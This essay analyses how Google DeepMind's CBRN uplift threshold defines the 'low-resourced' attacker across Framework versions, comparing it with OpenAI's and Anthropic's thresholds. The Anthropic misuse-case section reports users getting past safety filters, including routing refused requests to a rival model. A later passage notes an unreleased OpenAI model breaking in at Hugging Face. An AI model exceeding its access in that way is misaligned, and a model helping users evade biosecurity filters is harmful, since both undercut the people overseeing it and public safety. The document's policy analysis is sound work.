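# Google DeepMind's CBRN uplift threshold and the low-resourced actor

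## What the threshold is and what each version says

CBRN uplift level 1 is a threshold Google DeepMind uses to judge how dangerous its most capable AI models could be. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and "uplift" means how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Roughly, a model reaches the threshold when, without safeguards, it could help people of limited means do severe harm with CBRN weapons.

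The threshold is one of five in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (the Framework), the company's published rules for finding and managing severe risks from models such as its Gemini family. Google DeepMind was the third frontier AI company to adopt such a framework, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a team member at the AI governance research group GovAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with such policies and includes capability thresholds among their common elements.

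In version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current text, a model crosses the CBRN threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The type of actor matters because the amount of uplift depends on who receives it. A chatbot's explanation of a standard procedure is almost no help to a state laboratory full of specialists, but it might greatly help a person who has never met one. If the threshold counted any help to anyone, a model no more useful than a good textbook would cross it, whereas if it counted only help to the state laboratory, a model could become dangerous in other hands long before crossing it.

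Google DeepMind briefly states this reason in a note on protecting models from theft, where it describes low to medium resourced actors as the people "likely to experience the most CBRN uplift". The two other misuse thresholds in version 3.1, for cyber attacks and for manipulation, do not specify an attacker.

### How the Framework uses the threshold

The Framework calls such a threshold a "critical capability level", or CCL. To set one, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimal set of abilities a model needs "to play a role in causing such harm", as *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, puts it. A model can therefore reach a CCL even if it could help an attacker with only part of a path.

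A CCL describes the model without its safeguards, so a model can be at the CCL even if the public product refuses every dangerous request. Version 1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also counts abilities that the model does not yet show but that someone could foreseeably add through further training or software built around the model. A model at a CCL has not necessarily made an attack more likely in practice. Version 2 (2025) describes the CCLs as deliberately conservative and says it is unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm.

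A CCL triggers two kinds of safeguards. Deployment mitigations guard against misuse of a released model. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what people ask of it, closing accounts and checking users' identities. Security mitigations guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google needs both because anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, remove its refusals and avoid Google's monitoring.

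Under version 3.1, when a model reaches the CBRN threshold, staff build safeguards against the dangerous ability and test them, partly by attacking them. They then write up the remaining risk and add a safety case, which is a reviewable argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. A governance body inside the company must accept that argument before the model is released to outside users. After release, the safety case may be revised in response to monitoring.

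The procedure requires misuse safeguards only for external release, so Google can keep developing the model and using it internally without them. Google can also skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance body accepts the remaining risk. Version 2 required the review only before "general availability", which left out restricted releases altogether, so the later text is somewhat stricter on this point.

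### The wording in each version

Google DeepMind has published four versions of the Framework in 23 months. The table divides each version's threshold into the attacker, the help, the harm and the baseline against which Google measures the help. Version 1 has two rows because it has two biological thresholds.

| Version and date | Actor | Help | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (17 May 2024), "Bio amateur enablement level 1" | "a non-expert" | "significantly enabling" the development of "known biothreats" | more ability to cause "severe harm" | "compared to other means" |
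| 1 (17 May 2024), "Bio expert enablement level 1" | "an expert (i.e. PhD or above)" | "significantly enabling" the development of "novel biothreats" | "an incident of high severity" | none given |
| 2 (4 February 2025), "CBRN uplift 1" | "a low-resourced actor" | "significantly assist" with "dual-use scientific protocols" | "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | "not using generative AI systems" |
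| 3 (22 September 2025), "CBRN uplift level 1" | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | "without generative AI" |
| 3.1 (17 April 2026), "CBRN uplift level 1" | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | "without generative AI" |

No later version seems to have replaced 3.1. It is the newest version listed on Google DeepMind's safety page, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported that this was still so on 23 September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, also supports this, because it assesses CBRN risk against both the CCL and a tracked capability level (TCL), and version 3.1 was the first to have a TCL. The TCL is a lower threshold for harm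 that is significant but not severe.

Version 1 of the Framework uses "non-expert" in the definition and "malicious amateurs" in the explanation beside it, both of which describe what a person knows. Google DeepMind wrote that many biological threats were out of reach for non-experts because they did not know how harmful the agents could be or how to obtain and misuse them, and that a language model might close that gap. Version 1 does not mention money or equipment here. Those became relevant nine months later, when the wording changed to "low-resourced", which is often mistaken for the original phrase. Whether the new wording still describes the same person is a separate question.

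Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is less specific than version 2 about the kind of help a model would provide. Version 2 refers to "dual-use scientific protocols", which are laboratory procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses. Version 3 replaces these with "reference scenarios", which are threat scenarios that the company developed itself and does not describe in the Framework.

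The change to the baseline is important, though it appears in a footnote. In version 1, "other means" could cover whatever a non-expert might use instead, such as a library, a search engine or perhaps a rival company's chatbot. If rival chatbots count, a model would add little when equally able ones were already on the market. From version 2 on, the comparison is with a person who uses no generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like), so the availability of rival models does not affect whether a model has reached the threshold. The change was deliberate, because version 2 measures one of its cyber thresholds against "2024 AI technology and tooling" instead.

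Google measures the threshold against a world without generative AI, but it can consider competitors' models when deciding whether to release a model that reaches the threshold. Under versions 3 and 3.1, it may take into account that another company's public model is at the same level with weaker safeguards, on the ground that its own release would then add less risk.

### From biology to CBRN

Version 1 covers four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a collection of AI governance documents, lists the same four. Version 1 mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear risks only under future work, where Google DeepMind wrote that it was already testing its models for them and that they were "potential candidates for inclusion". Version 2 added them, and since then a single threshold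 has covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

So Google had at least signalled the widening in advance, but it did not extend its explanation to match. In version 1, the column beside each threshold gives a rationale for treating that ability as dangerous. In version 2, the corresponding column gives a recommended security level and the reasons for it. Google dropped the argument about gaps in knowledge and put nothing in its place for the three new kinds of weapon. It is not obvious that the old argument applies to them, most clearly in the case of a nuclear weapon, which needs material that no chatbot can supply.

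### The expert level that disappeared

The two biological thresholds in version 1 address different risks. The amateur level concerns how many people could carry out an attack, since a model that teaches non-experts to make a known threat would add to the specialists who could already do so. The expert level concerns how severe the worst attack could be, and the person to worry about is a trained scientist with a capable model. Google DeepMind noted that very few biological agents could cause harm of exceptional magnitude, and that new agents of that order, or enhancements to the existing ones, could raise the chance of a very severe attack or accident.

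Version 2 dropped the expert level, and no later version has restored it. Version 2's only CBRN threshold is based on the amateur level, with a new actor and a wider range of weapons, and without the words "expert" and "novel". The "level 1" in the threshold's name leaves room for a level 2, and versions 1 and 2 both mention higher CCLs as possible future work, but version 3.1 still has no second CBRN level.

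One possible defence of the omission is that the lower threshold would have triggered the safeguards first, because a model able to help an expert invent something new would for some time have been able to help a beginner with something old. This assumes that the two abilities rise together, which they may not, since a tool could be very useful to a trained researcher and baffling to everyone else. It also assumes that safeguards designed for the weaker attacker are strong enough for the better one.

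Another possible defence is that the threshold still covers some experts, because a scientist with a doctorate but no money or laboratory could count as low-resourced. But a well-funded team of experts would not, and "low to medium", the wording since version 3, covers only part of the range between the two. Google has made neither argument in any version of the Framework.

### What Google has said about its reasons

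Google DeepMind has said very little about why it made these changes. Its announcement of version 2 lists three key updates: recommended security levels for each CCL, a more consistent procedure for deployment safeguards, and an approach to models that deliberately undermine human control. The announcement does not mention the new actor, the move from biology to CBRN, or the loss of the expert level. Version 2 itself includes one general remark, that the company has "updated our CCLs and underlying threat models from version 1.0". This attributes the changes to the company's analysis of threats but gives none of that analysis.

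The lack of explanation for the change to the expert biological level is more noticeable because Google DeepMind explained other changes in the same document. In one footnote, it says why it removed the autonomy threshold (the section on misalignment now covers most of that risk) and what its threat models imply for the rest. In another, it says why it replaced the graded levels of version 1 with one procedure for deployment safeguards.

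The cyber thresholds also shifted from skill to resources between versions 1 and 2. One threshold in version 1 was about enabling "an amateur" to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its nearest counterpart in version 2 is about cutting the cost or resources of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, and the note beside it refers to "fairly well-resourced threat actors". This is indirect evidence that Google decided to change how it describes attackers in general, rather than just wording the biology row loosely, but Google has not confirmed this inference.

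*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the company's announcement of version 3, gives only a general reason for the changes, which is that the company sharpened its CCL definitions to identify "the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". This reason covers the CCLs as a whole, and the announcement does not discuss the actor phrase. It fits that phrase poorly, because adding "medium" brings more attackers within the definition. If the CBRN threshold became sharper in September 2025, it must have done so in the clauses on help and harm.

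Version 3.1 is the first with an itemised change log. The log has six entries, including new tracked levels, stronger security and a glossary, but none concerns the wording of the CBRN threshold, which did not change. The glossary has entries for CCLs, alert thresholds (set slightly below a CCL to give early warning) and safety cases, but none for "low to medium resourced actors". The GovAI team member who reviewed *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* thought the update was an improvement overall, but listed among its weak points that Google could better justify its chosen thresholds.

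## What "low-resourced" means and how it differs from "low-skill"

No version of the Framework defines "low-resourced", even though the term determines whose abilities count. The definition matters because people often have skill without resources, or resources without skill. If "low-resourced" refers to money and equipment, Google's threshold covers a biology lecturer with no savings but not a wealthy sect with no biologists. If it loosely means "amateur", the threshold covers the sect but not the lecturer.

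### Two readings of the phrase

On a narrow reading of "low-resourced", resources include money, equipment, materials, staff and time, but not expertise, so a penniless virologist is low-resourced and a novice with a rich backer is not. On a broad reading, expertise is also a resource, and a novice is low-resourced for lacking it.

The narrow reading fits Google's use of the word elsewhere. In version 2, Google DeepMind notes beside one cyber threshold that "individuals with limited expertise" can already attack poorly defended organisations, and that automation would make this cheaper. Its note beside the next threshold mentions "fairly well-resourced threat actors". Google therefore used different terms for skill and means in the same table as the CBRN threshold, and it described the CBRN actor in terms of means. Version 1 uses the word similarly when it describes a model that could acquire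 resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. Resources there must mean money or computing power.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) weakly supports the same reading. Google says its open-ended test questions span different "threat actor profiles, resource levels, equipment used, and harm intended". Listing actor profiles separately suggests that resource levels don't include training, since otherwise the profiles would have little left to describe. But the list also separates equipment from resource levels, even though equipment is a resource on either reading, so Google probably didn't separate the categories with much care.

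The case for the broad reading starts with version 1, where Google explained the amateur threshold entirely in terms of missing knowledge. Version 2 kept a trace of that explanation when it described the help as "dual-use scientific protocols". Protocols can make up for not knowing what to do, but not for lacking a laboratory. If Google had in mind a competent biologist who is merely short of money, help with protocols would be an odd thing to measure. It would still make some sense, because biologists routinely look up and troubleshoot protocols, especially outside their own specialism. Google removed the phrase in version 3, so this evidence bears only on what "low-resourced" meant in 2025.

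How Google applies the threshold is better evidence of what "low-resourced" means. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind found that the model's answers lacked "the detail required for low-medium resourced threat actors to action". Missing detail mainly hinders people who cannot fill it in. Google also considered a laboratory trial with novices. Such a trial measures what untrained people can do in a working laboratory and provides very little evidence about trained people without one.

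The Frontier Model Forum, a body of AI companies that includes Google, also reads "low-resourced" broadly. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) quotes version 2's wording as one of the "slight variations" on a single threshold, which is whether a model significantly enables people "with limited scientific expertise" to obtain, make or use biological threats. The brief does not explain why "low-resourced" should mean limited expertise. Its list of companies whose thresholds distinguish attackers by expertise names Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google.

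Google's wording therefore fits the narrow reading better, although in practice Google applies the broad one. Since that practice determines which models get safeguards, the broad reading is probably the better guide to what Google does now. It is a less reliable guide to what Google has committed to, because the text would let a future assessor switch to the narrow reading.

### Five attackers on a grid

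The two readings are easiest to compare with skill and resources on separate axes.

| | Few resources | Ample resources |
|---|---|---|
| Little skill | An untrained person alone | A rich group with few competent scientists |
| Much skill | A trained biologist alone with little money | A skilled insider using an employer's laboratory |

A small team with a modest budget belongs somewhere near the middle.

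Skill and resources are separate measures of an attacker. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sorts possible attackers by training, facilities and budget. Its non-expert individuals are one to five people with a basic set-up at home and at most an undergraduate degree. Its highly skilled individuals are one to five people with relevant doctorates and perhaps access to a university facility. Both groups have the same budget, between $10,000 and $1 million, so a definition based on money alone could not distinguish them.

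The untrained person alone is the easy case, since they lack everything and every version of the wording covers them.

A trained biologist with little money is harder to classify. They are not a "non-expert", but they are "low-resourced" in the narrow sense. The broad reading gives no clear answer, because the biologist has expertise but lacks the other resources, and nobody has said how to combine these. If lacking any one resource is enough, then a billionaire with no scientific training is also "low-resourced", which is far from the term's ordinary meaning. If the resources are added together, a doctorate might lift the biologist out of the low-resourced group even if they cannot afford basic equipment.

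Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was a rich group. Righetti cites inflation-adjusted estimates that it was worth between $0.5 billion and $2 billion and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. He puts South Africa's state biological weapons programme at $30 million, though the comparison is loose because Aum's figure is not for biology alone. The sect's nerve gas killed people, but its biological efforts are not known to have killed anyone, so "few competent scientists" describes its biology better than its chemistry. Aum is far too rich to be low-resourced on the narrow reading, but it might qualify on the broad one if a shortage of the right scientists is enough by itself. Version 1's "non-expert" would have covered most but not all of its members.

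The Framework does not say whether Google counts equipment that an insider can use but does not own as part of his resources. Righetti gives Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory whom investigators suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001, as an example of a lone attacker. If the suspicion is right, the attacker had a government scientist's salary but could use equipment that no private person could easily buy. He would be low-resourced only if that equipment were left out. Counting it seems more sensible, since a pathogen grown in borrowed equipment is just as dangerous.

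With the small team, it is hard to decide whether to count only the team's own resources or also those of the organisation behind it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 show the problem, though they did not involve CBRN weapons. Righetti cites estimates that the plot cost about $900,000 in today's money and that al-Qaeda had an income of about $30 million a year. The hijackers were therefore a modestly funded team working for a fairly rich organisation.

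The next table gives the results for each wording.

| Attacker | "Non-expert" (version 1) | "Low-resourced" (version 2) | "Low to medium resourced" (versions 3 and 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained person alone | Yes | Yes on both readings | Yes on both readings |
| Trained biologist alone with little money | No | Narrow: yes. Broad: unclear | Yes on both readings |
| Rich group with few competent scientists | Mostly yes | Narrow: no. Broad: possibly | Narrow: no. Broad: possibly |
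| Skilled insider with an employer's laboratory | No | Narrow: only if the laboratory does not count. Broad: unlikely | Possibly on both readings |
| Small team with a modest budget | Depends on their training | Unclear on both readings | Yes on both readings |

### What a model can and cannot supply

An attacker who gets help from a chatbot still has to act in the physical world. Righetti names three barriers of knowledge or judgement that a future model might lower for a lone attacker trying to start an epidemic: identifying a pathogen that could cause one, planning the operation without getting caught, and learning laboratory skills that people normally pick up from a mentor. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) similarly describes the help as instruction, troubleshooting and choosing tools, and adds that a model may run some tools itself.

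A model can explain what to buy and save money by preventing mistakes, but it cannot provide materials or a working facility. The Frontier Model Forum warned in 2025 that information alone may not get an attacker into a laboratory or supply dangerous materials. The difficulty of getting material is nearly enough to stop someone from building a nuclear weapon. It may not be enough for a biological weapon, since Righetti rates getting the materials as only moderately difficult and the laboratory work as hard, while noting that experts disagree about how hard.

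An untrained person working alone therefore gains a great deal of knowledge from a model but still lacks everything else a weapon requires. That knowledge may be enough to worry about in biology, but almost certainly not in the nuclear case. A rich group with few scientists is more dangerous because a model supplies the expertise the group lacks. The group could try to hire experts instead, but any recruit might go to the police, and a chatbot without safeguards is less likely to expose the group.

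The trained biologist already has most of the knowledge, so a model can offer them speed, a second opinion and help outside their own field. According to Google DeepMind, outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro concluded that in chemistry and biology the model might save time for technically trained users but had minimal and "sometimes negative utility" for less trained ones. The insider gains least from ordinary help because they already have colleagues and a laboratory. The worry with insiders is that a much stronger model could make a worse weapon possible, which the Frontier Model Forum calls raising the ceiling of harm.

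Righetti's estimates allow a rough check on who would gain most. They are judgements based on case studies, interviews and forecasts, and they cover only attacks by one to five people that start an epidemic. He divides the people who might do this into about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. He estimates that without AI, 20% of the doctorate holders, 1% of the science graduates and 0.1% of the rest could make a virus in a laboratory. With a model that coaches people through the planning and the laboratory work, the shares rise to 40%, 11% and 1%. The increase among science graduates is partly an assumption, because he defines the scenario as one where an extra 10% of them succeed.

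He also assumes that a doctorate holder is about ten times as likely as a science graduate to try in a given year, and that people without doctorates would try twice as often once they had help. If we multiply these central estimates together and leave out the plots that the authorities would stop, doctorate holders make up about half of the capable attempts expected without AI, but only about a twentieth of the increase that AI brings.

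This is a fairly strong argument for caring about low skill, because all of these people have small budgets, so resources explain none of the difference between them. It also means that a threshold based on uplift would pick out different people from one based on total danger. The lone expert matters a lot to the existing danger but much less to the danger a coaching model would add.

Google may talk about resources partly because the term works better for cyber attacks, where Google adopted it at the same time. Much of the cost of a cyber attack is skilled labour and software, and a model can supply both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of its Claude models, says that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individual hackers. A good model gives a hacker with a laptop some of the resources of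 a larger team. A would-be bioterrorist can learn from the same model but still needs a laboratory.

### Skilled users in Anthropic's misuse cases

The same report from September 2026 is the best public evidence that companies need to consider skilled users as well as novices. In it, Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

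In one case, Anthropic's automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application presented the work as civilian, but it was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available. The platform's developer had arranged for requests that Claude refused to go to a competitor's model. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters confined that work to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that their help was mainly clerical.

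The other three cases got past the filters. A reseller's customer took about an hour to have Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The application mentioned access to high-containment facilities. The filter let it through because the research was meant to weaken a virus to understand it. The remaining two researchers worked on venoms and toxins under state-supported programmes, largely with medical goals, and one told Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague.

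The toxin case matters most for how a threshold is worded. Anthropic says its filter left the work largely alone "by design", because the filter is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons. These users were not novices, and the compounds were new. The company's choice of which attacker to worry about when it designed its safeguards therefore determined what they later caught. Google could have the same gap if it builds its filters around low-resourced actors.

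Anthropic attributes the focus on novices to the limited abilities of its older models. Its tests showed that its 2025 models were far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It says it can no longer give that assurance, and it has put stricter limits on biological questions in recent models such as Claude Fable 5. It now argues that it can safely offer the strongest biological abilities only through programmes for users whose identity and institution it has checked.

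None of this shows that scientists are a bigger danger than amateurs. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) also describes an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists, who saw AI's chief threat as lowering the barrier to entry for less-skilled actors and for states.

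Anthropic's cases involve experts, but they don't really support Google's switch from "non-expert" to "low-resourced". At least some of these experts had state funding, institutional backing or high-containment laboratories, so they had ample resources. "Low-resourced" excludes them on either reading, and "low to medium" might cover a few of them at most. The cases better support the expert threshold that Google dropped after version 1, which specified a person's training but didn't limit their resources.

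### Is "low-resourced" a good way to describe the attacker?

The main advantage of "low-resourced", on the narrow reading, is that it covers capable people who are short of means. If the threshold said "non-expert" instead, a company could find its model useless to beginners but very useful to trained biologists, and correctly report that the model was below the threshold. The Gemini 3 Pro results showed a mild version of that pattern. Because Google DeepMind's threshold was about resources, and time is one of the resources a person working alone is short of, it had to consider whether saving a trained person time would lead to more harm. It judged the time savings too small to add expected harm at a severe scale. Whether or not that judgement was right, a threshold about non-experts would not have required it.

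On the narrow reading, "low-resourced" leaves out groups with money but few scientists, which "non-expert" covers. It does include biologists of modest means, who far outnumber sects with $60 million to spend on weapons, and one trained person may have been enough for the anthrax letters. But each rich group has more to gain from a model than each biologist does, because it lacks knowledge. Righetti's calculation leaves out such groups, so it can't settle which term is better. Having to choose seems a mistake, since a threshold could cover both by naming people who lack either skill or resources.

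The most serious complaint about "low-resourced" is that it is so vague that it is hard to test. Skill is easier to test, because a tester can recruit people with a known level of education, give half of them the model, and compare the results. Righetti defines his laboratory threshold this way, as a randomised trial in which an extra 10% of science graduates succeed at a task. To do the same for resources, a tester would first have to decide how much money the attacker has, what equipment they can use, how many friends will help and for how long. The Framework doesn't specify any of this, so two careful assessors who imagined different attackers could look at the same time savings and disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold.

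*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI team member, raises a similar problem with the threshold's description of harm. It criticizes Google for not explaining what separates "significant" from "severe" CBRN harm. The review does not object to the description of the actor. But if both the attacker and the harm are undefined, an outsider has very little to check Google's conclusions against.

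A defender of the wording could answer that the Framework is only the top-level document. Google judges uplift in reference scenarios, and in its expert-led tests of Gemini 3 Pro the experts tried to extract information that would help "specified actors", so its testers evidently work with more definite profiles than the Framework gives. A defender could also say that any fixed sum would be arbitrary and would soon be outdated as equipment gets cheaper, or that "non-expert" is vague too. The last point is fair. A chemist with a doctorate is in some sense a non-expert in virology, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that companies variously consider people with no scientific background, a general scientific education or an advanced biology degree.

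If the internal profiles are good, they answer part of the complaint, because Google's testers can measure something definite. People outside the company still cannot, and the published framework is supposed to reassure them. It is easy to justify keeping the attack scenarios secret, because a detailed attack plan is dangerous to publish, but much harder to justify keeping the size of the attacker's budget secret. Righetti publishes team sizes, education levels and budgets for five kinds of attacker without explaining how to carry out an attack. Google DeepMind itself uses a published scale when it discusses who might steal a model, since version 3.1 refers to a class of thieves defined by the research organisation RAND. A few similar lines about the CBRN attacker, with skill and means stated separately, would remove most of the problem. The vagueness of "low-resourced" is therefore a better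 reason to define it than to go back to "non-expert".

### What "medium" adds

In version 3, Google added the word "medium", which on its own can only make the threshold easier to reach. But Google also rewrote the clauses on help and harm, so the threshold as a whole may have become easier or harder to reach.

On the narrow reading, "medium" adds small teams with a modest budget, people with a decent private laboratory, and perhaps the insider. On the broad reading, it also adds people with some training. A biologist with no money may be low-resourced or medium-resourced, depending on how one counts expertise, but now falls within the range either way. The two readings agree on more cases than they did under version 2.

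They still disagree about the rich group with few scientists, where the upper limit of "medium" matters. The Framework gives an indirect clue in version 3.1, which describes security measures against "well-resourced non-state external actors", so Google DeepMind evidently considers some non-state groups above medium. A sect with hundreds of millions of dollars would surely be one of them. But that passage is about people who might break into Google's systems, and the Framework doesn't state that the same scale applies to people who might build a weapon.

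Other writers use similar words for much larger organisations. Anthropic's higher CBRN threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum quoted it in 2025, was about "moderately resourced state programs". Righetti describes a "moderately capable group" as having a budget of $10 million to $1 billion and plausibly some connection to a state. If Google meant something similar by "medium", its threshold would cover Aum Shinrikyo and several governments, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text.

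Google's published results do not settle how many resources a "low-resourced" actor can have, because they group low- and medium-resourced actors together. The Gemini 3 Pro report gives a single set of conclusions for "low-medium resourced" actors. It says the model did not help them enough to reach the threshold, but not how close it came for a team with a million dollars compared with a person working at home.

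## How OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds describe the actor

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold much like CBRN uplift level 1, but they describe the attacker mainly by training.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for biological and chemical weapons. Models at the lower level, "High", need safeguards before release, and those at the upper level, "Critical", also need them during development. A model is High if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI counts only what the model adds to the tools people already had.

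OpenAI wrote this in April 2025 and may soon replace it. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The immediate problem was cybersecurity rather than biology. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to the hacking ability of the forthcoming Astra model and to an unreleased model's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, still applied the High threshold to novices and known threats.

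Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has two thresholds for weapons, one for known types and one for novel ones. A model reaches the first, which corresponds to Google's, if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The wording is from version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December.

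Anthropic's threshold used to cover all CBRN weapons, as METR's quotation from version 2.2 shows, but it now covers only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI likewise keeps nuclear and radiological threats in a separate category for research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, explains that a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge as well as special material and equipment. Google is therefore the only one of the three whose threshold includes nuclear weapons. Because training is not the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, it might make sense to describe attackers by their resources, but those with few resources would then be the wrong ones to worry about.

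### What the companies mean by a novice

OpenAI's novice already has some technical background, and Anthropic's example is a person with a science or engineering degree, so neither company means a complete beginner. This roughly matches the 20 million science graduates in Righetti's estimates, rather than the 200 million people with less training. The lower limit probably matters little in practice, because a model that could teach a complete beginner to make a weapon could surely teach a graduate.

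OpenAI's description is slightly narrower than Anthropic's because it requires a "relevant" background, presumably in biology or chemistry, while a software engineer would fit Anthropic's example. If a model helped biology graduates but not software engineers, OpenAI would have a clear case for rating it High, while Anthropic would have to decide whether helping some STEM graduates was enough.

Both companies say little about the attacker's resources. OpenAI's threshold concerns attacks by "non-state actors", which excludes governments but not rich sects. OpenAI mentions cost only in an earlier step, when it decides whether to track a type of risk. One test in that step is whether the same attacker could already do the same harm "for that cost" without frontier AI. Anthropic's safety recommendations for this level refer to "individual users and relatively small teams" but don't specify a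 budget.

An older version of Anthropic's threshold described the actor more clearly. As the Frontier Model Forum quoted it in May 2025, Anthropic assumed that attackers had money and up to a year to spend on the project, but "no initial specialized expertise". Such an attacker is nearly the opposite of a low-resourced actor. The assumption isolated the lack of knowledge, which a chatbot can help with. It also made the threshold easier to reach, since nobody could argue that a model fell short because its users would run out of money. The 2026 threshold omits this assumption, which seems a loss.

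### Four differences from Google's wording

| | OpenAI, High | Anthropic, known weapons | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | People with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as a STEM degree | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| What help counts | Meaningful help that enables them to create a threat | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Uplift in reference scenarios that adds expected harm at severe scale |
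| Known or novel threats | Known | Known | Not stated |
| Baseline | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | None stated | No generative AI |

OpenAI's wording refers only to help with creating the weapon, while Anthropic's refers to help with both creating and using it. If a model taught graduates to make a weapon but didn't help them deploy it, OpenAI could rate it High, while Anthropic could put it below the threshold if it read its own text literally. Google's wording doesn't single out any stage, so help with planning could count as much as help in the laboratory if it led to enough harm.

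OpenAI's and Anthropic's upper levels cover novel threats and involve a more skilled attacker. OpenAI's Critical level applies to a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete every step of making a biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's applies to a model that could replace a world-leading specialist on a "well-resourced team". In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of "a program with millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs from top universities. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May, saying only that the new text would "better track the threat model of concern".

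Anthropic's footnote is rough, but unlike Google's threshold, it describes the actor's money and training separately. Google has no upper CBRN level, but its single threshold might still cover some of what the old expert level did if any of Google's unpublished reference scenarios involves a novel weapon.

The baselines of OpenAI and Google are closer than they look, because neither includes a modern chatbot. OpenAI's attacker has only the tools of 2021, and ChatGPT came out in late 2022. But the baselines will diverge as search engines, databases and laboratory equipment improve, since Google's attacker can use the improvements and OpenAI's cannot. The same model would then seem less useful by Google's measure. The Forum's brief notes that a fixed year keeps the comparison from shifting but may become too inflexible. Anthropic used to compare its model with the online resources of 2023.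 It now gives a baseline only for novel weapons, and that baseline is the best AI models of 2023.

### A model that helps only trained people

Suppose a new model is very good at helping people who have doctorates in virology but no proper laboratory. It helps them rescue failed experiments and work with less equipment, so many more of them could make a known pathogen. People with only a bachelor's degree cannot follow its answers well enough to make progress. This example exaggerates the pattern that outside testers found with Gemini 3 Pro.

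By OpenAI's definitions, the model is not High, because virologists are not novices, and it is not Critical, because the pathogen is known and people still do the work. Virologists do have at least "a basic relevant technical background", but if that were enough to include them, the word "novice" would be redundant. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also counts against this reading. It repeats the High wording as its second tier and puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in its first, along with models hardly more useful than a search engine.

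Anthropic's thresholds don't cover the virologists either. They have too much training for the known-weapons threshold if a basic background is a maximum as well as a minimum, which Anthropic's older phrase about having no specialised expertise suggests. The novel-weapons threshold doesn't apply because the weapon isn't novel and a virologist without a laboratory is not a well-resourced team.

The model could cross Google's threshold, since "low to medium resourced" includes a trained biologist with little money. It would do so if the added harm were severe enough and Google's scenarios included something similar. Version 1 of Google's framework set an amateur level for known threats and an expert level for novel ones, which left the same gap as OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds.

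Some other companies have a level for experts working on known threats. Microsoft's "medium" level, as quoted by METR, covers a model that gives someone with a relevant PhD some assistance in developing a known CBRN threat. Meta's framework includes scenarios in which highly skilled people produce weapons equivalent to known ones, but those people belong to a "well-resourced group". Of these, only Microsoft's level clearly fits a virologist working alone with poor equipment, and it is not Microsoft's level of greatest concern.

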